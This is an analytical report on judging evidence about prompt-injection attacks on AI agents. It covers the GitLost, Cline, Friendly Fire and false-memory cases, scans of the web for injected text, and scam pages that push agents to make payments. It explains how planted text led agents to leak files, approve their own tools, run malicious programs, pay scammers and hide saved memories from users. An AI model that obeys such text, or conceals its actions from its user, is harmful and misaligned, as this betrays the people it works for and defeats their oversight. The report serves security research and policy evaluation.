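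Judging harm by what an agent can access would make nearly every agent critical. Any assistant that can read a mailbox and send email could in principle leak the whole mailbox, so a security team would learn little about which agents to fix first. An agent also may not use its access as the attacker wants. CAISI reported separate results for five attacker goals, and an agent that readily ran a malicious program was much less likely to steal files.

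Rating by the demonstrated effect avoids both problems, because anyone can check the claim against what happened. It also discourages headlines about stolen data when nobody has stolen any. But a rater still has to decide how to classify the demonstration. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, classes that flaw as an "AI incident" partly because, according to its AI-generated explanation, proof-of-concept attacks "demonstrated actual data exfiltration". Researchers who extract their own test data show that a leak is possible, but nobody has suffered one. If such tests counted as incidents, the number of incidents would rise whenever researchers ran more of them.

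Demonstrated effects can also understate what an attacker could do next, even with the permissions the agent starts with. According to Willison, the agent could edit its own settings in several of the attacks Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. The planted text got it to approve further tools or commands in advance, which it could then run without asking the user. A rater who looked only at the original list of approved commands would have underestimated the worst case.

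The disagreement about which harms are plausible is smaller if each step from the demonstration to the harm has to be justified. In GitLost, publishing a different file from the same private repository would have needed the same credential and the same comment tool, so that harm is close to what Noma showed. Copying a whole organisation's code would take much more. The agent would have to find the repositories, read thousands of files and post them in comments of limited length, without the model refusing or anyone stopping it. An outsider might not know what the private repositories are called, though the 2025 attack shows that an agent can be made to reveal their names. On the evidence, the attack could not have planted malicious code in a private repository, because the workflow could only read other repositories.

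Researchers can test many of these steps without endangering anyone. Noma could put a fake password in its test repository and run the attack 50 times to see whether the agent publishes the password as readily as a README. If the agent published it in 20 runs, nobody could reasonably object that the model would have refused to leak anything sensitive. If it refused every time, the worst plausible effect of that attack would be much less serious than the agent's credential alone suggests, although a better-worded attack might still succeed.

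The choice of rating also depends on the decision. An owner deciding whether to give an agent an organisation-wide credential should consider the worst plausible effect, since the credential may stay in place for years while models and attacks change. A vendor with twenty reported flaws and time to fix five this week needs an estimate of expected harm, even a rough one, because a dramatic attack on a setting that almost nobody uses may be less urgent than an unremarkable one on the default. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed exploitation of GitLost two months after disclosure. That is mildly reassuring about the harm done by then, but it is not a reason for an owner to keep the credential.

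## What attacks observed in real use show

Neither GitLost nor EchoLeak has a known victim. Other reports describe prompt injection "in the wild", meaning outside research, but they use the phrase for four different observations. In the landlord example, these would be:

1. Someone finds the stranger's message in a mailbox.
2. The assistant opens the message.
3. The assistant obeys it and marks the landlord's notice as read.
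4. The tenant misses the deadline.

A scan of mailboxes could establish the first. The second requires the assistant's logs, and the third also requires some reason to think the message caused the action. The tenant may be the only one who knows about the fourth. Most field reports establish only the first, and news coverage sometimes supplies the rest.

### Injected text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Soheil Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. More than half of the original matches were something else, such as tutorials. Google had the same problem in its own scan, because many pages discuss prompt injection without attempting it.

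Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, some with more than one purpose. More than half (8,894) were meant to disrupt the model's work, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots by getting them to identify themselves. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt.

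Site owners wrote about four fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl pages. Most of these injections are therefore messages from a site's owner to any AI system that visits, whereas in the landlord example a stranger attacks somebody else's assistant.

About half of the 15,387 messages were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Many agents would never see these messages because they work from the page's visible text.

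The injected texts rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues replayed them on models that only had to summarise each page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 0.2% when given the server's full response, but about a quarter of the full-response runs failed, mostly because the input was too long. An agent with tools and a different task might be more or less likely to follow the injections.

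The count of injections is a minimum. A search for known phrases misses disguised text and most text in other languages, and a site can show an injection to AI agents alone. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections. Common Crawl also contains no private mailboxes, where the landlord attack would take place.

Google reached similar conclusions from a scan published in April 2026. The scan used an archive of 2–3 billion pages a month and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google found some malicious text, including commands to delete a user's files, but thought those commands unlikely to work. Its researchers mostly found "individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection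 Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not say how common they were, so the increase may have started from a very small number. AI News (2026) attributed to Google a warning that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google's scan only found pages containing injections and couldn't have detected a hijacked agent.

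Established companies also use prompt injection on agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud will stop sending agents prompts that ask for local data and operating instructions. The company had used these prompts as an anti-abuse measure. The report confirms that the company sent them, but not that any agent handed over data.

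### Pages that ask agents to pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two live scam sites with text aimed at AI agents. One was a fake documentation page for a piece of software, where hidden text told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told models to treat it as the official one.

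The scammers had manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find the pages. Some agents may well have read them, but Zscaler reported only its own agent doing so. It gave that agent payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money, and four of the models paid. Two models accepted the other site, a fake, as legitimate when they had nothing reliable to compare it with, but none did when they also had the real site.

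Zscaler's claim that these tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact" is too strong, because the payments were made in a sandbox. The best evidence about real victims is the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet. According to SC Media, the wallet had received money, but not in the small amount that the page requested. Zscaler suspects that the payments came from earlier scams. Even a matching payment could have come from a human, because the page offered human visitors the same options. Some victims may also have paid by card, which the wallet wouldn't show.

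An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that attackers caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses". The summary seems to have confused the real web pages with the payments made in a sandbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report, distinguishes between them.

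A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. This is evidence of what they intend, but they can develop a tool without having planted any text, so the report doesn't establish even the first observation.

### Eleven days on one website

In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), Martin Monperrus tried to observe directly whether AI agents would follow hidden instructions. From 12 to 23 April 2026, he hid text on pages of his own website, choosing one of three texts at random for each page. Each text asked AI agents to visit another address on the site and to include in the request their own name and a code identifying the text. A simple program could copy the code from the page, but the name had to come from the agent, so a request with both would have been good evidence that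 a model had followed the instruction.

The server logged 59 requests, of which 11 were set-up tests. None of the 48 outside requests contained both the code and a real name. Eleven contained only the code (ten, by another count in the same results), and one contained only a name.

Monperrus concludes that GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, carried out all three instructions, because it visited the address with the code. But it left the name blank or sent the placeholder that agents were supposed to replace. A program that visits every address it finds on a page would do the same, which is how he explains similar requests from another crawler, Bytespider. He could have tested this explanation by hiding a second address with no instruction attached. If crawlers had visited both equally often, that would have suggested the instruction made no difference.

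The experiment is also weak evidence that agents resist such text. Monperrus doesn't report how many agents read the pages, so the success rate is unknown. Most of the visitors he identified were crawlers rather than assistants working for a user. The test ended when someone reported the hidden text to his hosting provider as a policy violation.

### The Cline release

An incident involving Cline, an open-source coding assistant, reached real users. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line package on npm, a public site from which programmers install software. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was that the package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

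The security company StepSecurity estimated that there were roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Automated systems probably account for some of them. Cline says nobody took user data and calls the impact low.

The attacker very probably got in through prompt injection. Since December, Cline had used Claude to sort new GitHub issues, with the relaxed setting that Daelman had warned about in *PromptPwnd*. Any GitHub user could start the agent, and the agent could run commands. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January. He had tested it on a copy of the project. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that Claude obeyed the planted text in every attempt, but doesn't give the number of attempts. After more than five weeks without a substantive answer, Khan published his findings on 9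 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Someone else had already used the flaw. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in Cline's release workflow around the start of February, but couldn't tell how the attacker had got in. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, later recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with an injection in its title. The attacker had apparently copied the injection from Khan's test project, which was public at the time. Khan's demonstration therefore predicted the real attack correctly and probably helped to cause it.

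The injection alone could not have published the package, because the agent that sorted issues had no permission to change Cline's code or release software. The attack also relied on an ordinary security weakness that connected the agent's workflow to the one for nightly test releases, and on the credential for test releases working for official ones too. The stolen credential still worked eight days after the injection flaw was removed, because Cline had deleted the wrong credential on 9 February.

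Nobody has published a log of Claude following the instructions in the January issue, but the planted text, the signs of tampering and the stolen credential fit together well. The attacker's motive is less clear. Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, though on thousands of computers whose owners had not agreed to it.

The table sorts the main reports by what they observed outside a test environment.

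| Report | Text planted | Agent read it | Agent obeyed | Victim harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Yes | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Google | Yes | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Zscaler | Yes | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Monperrus | Yes, by the researcher | Crawlers fetched it | Unclear | No harm intended |
| Cline | Yes | Very probably | Very probably | Yes, but mildly |

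The injections in *BrowseSafe++* would also count as read, because they come from pages that a deployed browser agent had visited.

### Thirty-six attacks, almost all demonstrations

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) appear to offer much more evidence of real attacks. They analysed 36 "studies and real-world incidents" from February 2023 to January 2026, and say in their abstract that at least 21 passed through four or more stages of a kill chain, the sequence of stages in an attack. Their seven stages are getting text in front of the model, overcoming its restrictions, exploring what it can reach, surviving beyond one session, receiving new instructions remotely, spreading to other systems, and achieving the attacker's goal.

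The number is about right, since the paper's detailed table contains 22 such attacks. The introduction's figure of "at least fifteen" matches the count for 2025–26 alone. None of the 36 attacks passed through more than five stages.

But all 22 appear to be demonstrations, and so do 13 of the other 14 cases. Many, including EchoLeak, targeted real products, but researchers or journalists carried them out to test what was possible. The exception is Freysa, an AI agent that lost $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such an attack, but Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try to persuade the agent to give up its prize fund. The attack was also a direct injection and passed through only three stages.

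The 36 cases therefore include no confirmed attack on an unwilling victim. They are good evidence that multi-stage attacks are possible on products people use, but not that criminals carry them out.

A four-stage attack can also be simpler than it sounds. The email to the tenant's assistant might qualify, because it arrives, overrides the assistant's instructions, stays in the mailbox where the assistant may read it again, and gets the notice marked as read. Brodt and colleagues count text that stays in a mailbox or document as surviving beyond one session. Without that rule, five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages, leaving 17.

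The share of cases with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to 15 of 21 in 2025–26. Agents gained memory and more tools in that period, which made longer attacks possible. But the trend may reflect research more than what criminals do, because researchers have more reason to publish attacks that do something new, and the paper covers prominent cases rather than a random sample.

### How often attackers use known flaws

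Attackers are not known to exploit most flaws in ordinary software. The security company VulnCheck puts the share they exploit at about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, so 1.4% is still about 1,400 flaws.

At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, a group of 36 flaws would include no exploited ones about 60% of the time. The lack of known criminal use among the cases in *The Promptware Kill Chain* therefore doesn't show that prompt injection flaws are safer than others. The chance of finding no exploited flaws at that rate would fall below 5% only in a group of about 213 or more.

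The rate for prompt injection is probably different. Attackers might exploit a larger share of published injection flaws, because these tend to affect popular products, while many of the 100,000 are in software that few people use. But the rate could also be lower, because attackers who learn of an ordinary flaw can usually still find people who haven't installed the update, and a hosted assistant seldom has such users.

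The rate is also harder to define for prompt injection, because many injection flaws have no CVE entry and it is unclear whether a reworded attack counts as a new flaw. The 1.4% is a reasonable first guess at the share of disclosed flaws that attackers will use, but it does not estimate the chance that a particular agent will be hijacked.

### Why there are so few confirmed victims

Attackers may be failing. The text that Khodayari and colleagues found was mostly crude and rarely worked, and Google's researchers didn't see widespread use of the advanced techniques from published research. This explanation is well supported for text on public web pages but much less so for targeted attacks, because the scans could not see private messages and a skilled attacker would not use a standard phrase.

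Victims may also fail to notice an attack. A hijacked agent acts through the user's own account, so a $3 payment looks like an ordinary purchase, and a message the agent marked as read looks like one the user has read. The number of known cases depends on how many attacks succeed and what share of those is traced to an injection. If that share were one in a hundred, two known cases would imply about 200 successful attacks.

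The Cline incident suggests that attacks are hard to trace even when they happen in public. The attacker retitled and closed the January issue within minutes, and it was later deleted. Bargury recovered it only because an independent archive records public GitHub activity. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and found no unauthorised releases. If the attacker had kept the credential and never used it, the theft might still be unconfirmed. A private mailbox has no public archive, so an attack on the tenant would probably be even harder to reconstruct.

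The remaining possible explanation is that few agents are yet worth attacking. The scam Zscaler found can only make money from agents that can pay, and most of the injection text on the public web targets crawlers and search systems. Criminals also have ordinary phishing, which already works on people. If this is the main reason, the number of victims could rise quickly as more people give agents access to their money, even if the models become somewhat harder to fool.

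All three explanations are probably partly true, and the public evidence can't separate them. Companies that run agents could better distinguish them by using their own logs to identify pages and messages with planted instructions, count how often an agent read one, and check whether its next action matched the instruction. If agents read many planted instructions but rarely acted on them, that would be good evidence that the attacks are failing. Few exposures would point to limited adoption, while many matching actions that no user had reported would point to detection as the main problem.

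## How much weight a demonstration deserves

Companies seldom publish such logs, so decisions about AI agents rest largely on demonstrations. If the stranger's email works even once, we know that someone can hijack the tenant's assistant, and later failures don't change that. But we can't tell from one success whether the email works every time or once in a thousand. We learn even less from a failure to repeat the attack, because the assistant may be safe or the second attempt may have been unlucky.

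Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of tries against a fragile product and 0.1% against a sturdy one. A researcher makes a single try against one of them, thinking it equally likely to be either. A success would be 50 times as likely on the fragile product, so it would make the researcher 98% sure that the product was fragile. A failure would be only 1.05 times as likely on the sturdy product, so it would make the researcher only 51% sure that the product was sturdy.

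### Undisclosed attempts

Most researchers try more than once, but many report only that the attack worked, not how many tries they made. The more tries they allowed themselves, the less a success shows about the product.

| Tries allowed | Chance of a success on the fragile product | Chance of a success on the sturdy product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 32 |
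| 200 | Nearly 100% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% | 1.2 |

A reader who starts with even odds that the product is fragile should be 97% sure of it if an attack succeeds within 20 tries, but only 54% sure if it succeeds within 2,000. If the researcher doesn't report the number of tries, and the reader thinks 20 and 2,000 are equally likely, the reader should be 65% sure.

Knowing the exact number of tries can even reverse the conclusion. If the first success came on the 20th try, the product is about 19 times likelier to be the fragile one than the sturdy one. If it came on the 200th, the sturdy one is more than 400 times likelier, because a fragile product would almost certainly have failed sooner. The two are about equally likely if the first success came around the 78th try. A demonstration that took 200 tries still proves that the attack is possible, but it is also evidence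 that the product resists attacks fairly well.

Real attempts are messier than this. Researchers learn from their failures, so later tries may be better than earlier ones, and choosing the best of many wordings favours attacks that worked by luck. Even so, reporting "about thirty tries over two days" would help a reader far more than giving no number.

With enough attempts, attackers can break nearly any agent. An earlier Gray Swan competition tested 22 models in 44 scenarios, covering prompt injection and other ways of making agents break their rules. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attackers beat every model at least once in each of four categories, with an average success rate of 12.7%. Knowing that one of those models had been broken would not have helped anyone choose among them.

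### What discoverers, vendors and the press gain

Security companies get publicity when they break a famous product and usually have nothing to announce when they fail. Many also sell protection. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study of the add-ons that link chatbots to services such as Gmail, ends with an advertisement for the company's monitoring service.

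A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, and some claims are easy to check. In May 2026, the security company Manifold told Anthropic about two flaws in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. In July, The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the latest version and found both flaws still in the code. After that, Manifold's motives gave little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, though they could still have affected how Manifold described the danger.

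Vendors have the opposite incentive, since a closed report looks better than an open one. Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports within a day and closed both. It said an earlier report already covered the first flaw, and that it would keep that report open until it had a complete fix. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked the earlier report as resolved before 9 June, yet Manifold found the relevant code unchanged on 7 July. Anthropic may have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, but outsiders couldn't tell. A closed or resolved report is therefore weak evidence that the vendor has fixed the flaw.

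News outlets gain from broad claims, and automated summaries can report possible harm as if it had already happened. In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme demonstrated an attack on Claude Code. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes "direct harm to developers through potential unauthorized access", although potential access hasn't yet harmed anyone.

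### OpenAI's 50% rule

In March 2026 OpenAI started a bounty programme for safety problems, including prompt injection against its agents. OpenAI accepts injections that get an agent to do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, but the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI doesn't explain the figure, but a likely purpose is to keep its staff from spending time on lucky attacks they can't reproduce. If an attack works half the time, five tries have a 97% chance of reproducing it at least once, and five failures in a row after a repair are decent evidence that the repair worked. An attack that works 10% of the time needs 33 tries for the same assurance.

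But the rule excludes attacks that would serve a patient attacker well. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent tries. Someone who can email the tenant every day for a week would do about as well with it as with one try of an attack that just meets OpenAI's threshold. Someone who uses it on ten thousand exposed agents could expect to hijack a thousand of them. As models become harder to fool, more of the attacks worth using on a large scale will probably fall below 50%.

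The announcement also leaves open how many runs a researcher needs. In a test of ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short 17% of the time. It is also unclear what counts as one attack. If seven emails sent together count as one attack, the 10% attack qualifies.

A fixed threshold also doesn't separate how often an attack works from how strong the evidence is that it works. Two successes in two runs appear to satisfy the rule, though the confidence interval for the true rate starts at 34%. Twenty successes in 200 runs don't satisfy it, though the interval of 7% to 15% leaves no real doubt that the attack works. OpenAI could keep most of the rule's benefit by asking for the number of runs and accepting lower rates when an attacker can easily repeat the attack or when the harm is severe. It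 does consider some other flaws case by case, but only those outside its listed categories, so this may not help someone who reports an injection that works 10% of the time.

The rule is a reasonable way to ration staff time, but it does not define which attacks are dangerous, and an ineligible report may still describe a dangerous one.

### Friendly Fire and the advice to governments

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, based a far-reaching recommendation on one exploit. Its *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, describes Friendly Fire, an attack on coding agents that review other people's code. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added files to a copy of an open-source library, then asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. In the added documentation, they recommended a security check that actually launched a malicious program, and the agents ran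 it. Both agents were in optional modes where an AI classifier approves commands it judges safe, so no person had to approve the program.

In a summary of the research, the AI Now Institute argues that such flaws "cannot be remediated at the model level" and that the usual safeguards outside the model will fail too. It concludes that governments must reconsider using these agents for cyber defence, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

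There is good evidence that the attack works. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also succeeded without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They published the files for others to test, but replaced the malicious program with a harmless one. An agent that inspects and runs a harmless program has made a smaller mistake, so a replication with these files is a slightly different test. AI laboratories and researchers can ask for the original. The success rate is unknown because the team reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no counts.

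The claim about models is harder to establish. The success on four models, which The Hacker News (2026) calls the "grounded basis" for the claim, shows only that ordinary updates had not removed the weakness by July 2026. A later update still might. David C's argument about how models process text is better support, as are the many defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. But even if nobody can eliminate prompt injection, as this evidence suggests, developers may still be able to make it much rarer. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, although the attacker had practised on older models.

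The institute's explanation, that the agents confused data with instructions, is also debatable. The user had asked for a security test, and the documentation offered one. A hurried contractor might have run it too. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the code it supposedly came from, and ran it anyway. That looks at least partly like poor judgement about what is safe to run, and a rule in the harness could stop the program from running regardless of the model's judgement.

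The institute's claims about safeguards outside the model go furthest beyond its evidence. One such safeguard is a sandbox, and the attack didn't try to escape from one. Milanov and Khlaaf point to two known flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox. These are good evidence that a sandbox can fail, but an attacker would still need an unpatched flaw of this kind on the target machine. Another safeguard is to have a person approve each command. The institute objects that this defeats the purpose of automation and that tired people approve things without looking. Both objections are fair, but they don't show that approval never stops the attack. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings do stop it.

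Even if every technical claim were right, the advice to governments would need a comparison with the alternatives. An agency that stops using AI agents to look for flaws may miss some they would have found, and human analysts sometimes run malicious code too. Milanov and Khlaaf reply that the case for AI in cyber defence rests on unproven claims about AI in attack, which makes the risks hard to weigh. If so, the evidence is too weak for agencies to either deploy agents or reject them with confidence.

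The exploit therefore supports the institute's weaker advice, to "reconsider", because one credible exploit is reason enough for a government to review any plan to let an agent approve its own commands while it reads outside code. The institute also advises organisations not to use agentic AI in sensitive contexts at all. Supporting that advice would require evidence that agents remain dangerous on isolated machines with no passwords and no route to anything important, which Friendly Fire did not test.

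### Four demonstrations and one supposed flaw

Several demonstrations can support a general claim better than one can, if they all show the same thing. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four pieces of research from July 2026 as "one problem wearing four masks". It argues that the model behaved properly in every case and that the failure lay in what surrounded it.

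| Research | What happened | Did a stranger's text mislead the model? | Direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Another extension could forge a click and start a built-in task | No | Reject forged clicks |
| False memories | An email got an agent to save something false | Yes | Control what emails can add to memory |
| Poisoned model | Ten bad training examples led a model to write insecure code | No | Verify where the model came from |
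| Changing connectors | Researchers recorded changes over six weeks | There was no attack | Review changes after approval |

The argument fits Claude for Chrome well. The extension didn't check whether a click came from a person, so any other extension that could run a script on Claude's website could fake a click and start one of nine fixed tasks, including one that reads the user's email. By default, the user still had to approve the task. The flaw didn't depend on which Claude model the user chose. Manifold says one line of code would stop the forged clicks.

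In the false-memory study, the model did not behave properly, since it followed a stranger's text and hid the result from its user. The study appears to be *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a single email could plant a false memory, keep the agent from mentioning it, and affect a later conversation. The attack met all three conditions in 49 of 56 cases on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on an agent built with Anthropic's software and Sonnet 4.6. The tests ran in isolated containers with invented users.

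Those high rates also depend on the agent working unattended. When a user asked OpenClaw to check the mail, the attack succeeded in 42 cases. When the user also asked the agent to report what it had done, the attack succeeded in only one, but the agent still saved the false memory in 38 of the 56 cases. The request mostly exposed the attack rather than preventing it, which helps only if the user reads the reply and deletes the memory.

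Researchers at the security company Semgrep spent less than £75 training the poisoned model to write insecure code, so it was compromised before it read anything. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes much of Semgrep's reasoning and treats the danger as one of integrity, meaning that users need proof of how the model was made and whether it has been altered. Neither a click check nor a filter on incoming email would provide that proof.

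PromptArmor's study contains no attack. The company found that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed in six weeks, sometimes by gaining the power to edit or delete files. The reported rate of one change every nine minutes is less alarming than it sounds because it covers all the connectors together. It works out to roughly 6,700 changes, or an average of one per connector about every 16 days, and 63% of the connectors had no recorded changes.

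In all four cases, software with a user's authority may act on something it shouldn't trust. SQL injection exploits the same flaw, and so does a fake invoice that fools an office worker. Identifying a shared flaw is useful if one repair would help in every case, but each of these cases needs its own.

Rehberger's disclosures from August 2025 are better evidence of a common weakness. Willison notes that every attack began by exposing a model to untrusted content, and the attacks worked on products from many companies. But the disclosures cover only successful attacks, so they can't show how often such attacks work.

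### Disclosures, benchmarks and what to report

Some security researchers argue that the field needs reproducible disclosures more than benchmarks. They say an attack's success rate in a simulator is little guide to any real system, because a real system's security depends on details such as who can start the agent and which credentials it holds. The simulators that missed most of the working attacks on GitHub are evidence for this view, as is the image-loading attack on ChatGPT.

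Faced with the same kind of gap, CAISI instead recommended that researchers keep improving and expanding shared tests, because these give security research a common foundation. It also published its own extended and improved version of AgentDojo.

A disclosure can establish that a particular product was vulnerable. But each researcher chooses a different target and makes a different number of attempts, so even a hundred disclosures can't show which product is safest or whether agents are improving. A benchmark can show both for the conditions it covers, but it can't show that a real deployment is safe if the conditions there are different. Anyone securing one product should put disclosures first, but everyone else would have only anecdotes without benchmarks. Each kind of evidence also improves the other, because a disclosed attack can become a test case, and a disclosure with 200 counted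 runs is already a small benchmark.

Advocates of reproducible disclosure have proposed what a report should contain. The table compares their proposal with Friendly Fire, which meets much of it. They ask for failed attempts and what stopped them, and the table's row on runs goes slightly further by including a count of every run.

| What to report | What Milanov and Khlaaf reported |
|---|---|
| Exact model, harness and versions | Four models and five software versions |
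| Who can start the agent, and with what privileges | The user starts a review of an altered library |
| What the agent sees | The altered library and the user's exact request |
| Credentials, sandbox and network limits | A standard installation on Linux, with automatic approval on |
| Exact attack text and the effect observed | The full files, with a harmless program; the original program ran, and the attack stopped there |
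| Number of runs, successes and failures | "Numerous" successes, with no counts |
| Failed attempts and what stopped them | Other versions that worked, but no list of failures |

Reports should include failed attempts because they show which protections worked. In the GitHub tests by Isbarov and colleagues, for example, the sandbox and network limits stopped simpler attempts before an attack succeeded. An owner who reads only about the successful attack might loosen those limits without realising that they had stopped others.

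A report should also include the results of a comparison run without the planted text, the dates of the tests, and the rule for deciding what counts as a success. It should describe the observed effect before giving any estimate of the worst possible effect, so that readers can tell what was observed from what was estimated.

Publishing the exact attack text can help attackers. The Cline attacker apparently copied the injection from Khan's public test project. A researcher can limit that risk by first giving the working attack to the vendor and a few independent testers, then publishing it after the flaw is fixed. The number of runs is almost useless to an attacker, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving it out.

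### Evidence for three decisions

A designer needs the least evidence. One attack that works on the designer's own configuration is enough to justify removing an unnecessary permission, even if the attack took hundreds of tries, because the change is easy to make and also protects against untried attacks. The designer still needs to know which condition the attack depends on. A failure to reproduce someone else's attack is no reason to keep the permission. To judge whether a repair worked, the designer should test the original attack many times and then have someone try to bypass the repair.

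A buyer comparing products needs to know how often attacks succeed on each, since somebody has probably broken every product at least once. The products should face the same attacker goals and the same number of tries, with success judged the same way and with the tools and permissions that the buyer intends to use. Fixed attacks developed on one product would be unfair to it, so the test should include attackers who adapt to each product with equal budgets. A buyer would need about 1,100 independent tests of each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 4% and 2%. Few buyers can run that many tests, and most would do better to ignore small differences and compare what each product allows a hijacked agent to do.

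The comparison also goes out of date. During PromptArmor's study, the Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could destroy data rose from none to four. A buyer who tested the first version would need to repeat at least part of the test on the second.

A regulator should need more evidence for a rule that would be more burdensome if the danger turned out to be small. One reproducible demonstration is enough to require a vendor to investigate, keep logs or warn its customers. It may also be enough to require a power station to keep any agent that reads outside material away from the control systems, because one successful attack there could do irreversible damage and isolation is an ordinary precaution.

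Banning a whole class of agents would require much more evidence. The regulator would have to know how many deployments have the vulnerable settings, how often attacks succeed in them, what harm follows, and what people would use instead. Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of ordinary software flaws, but that doesn't establish how often they exploit flaws in agents, and public reports contain too few confirmed victims to estimate a rate. However, a regulator may be able to require companies to search their logs for planted instructions and report how often their agents followed them, which researchers and buyers can't do.
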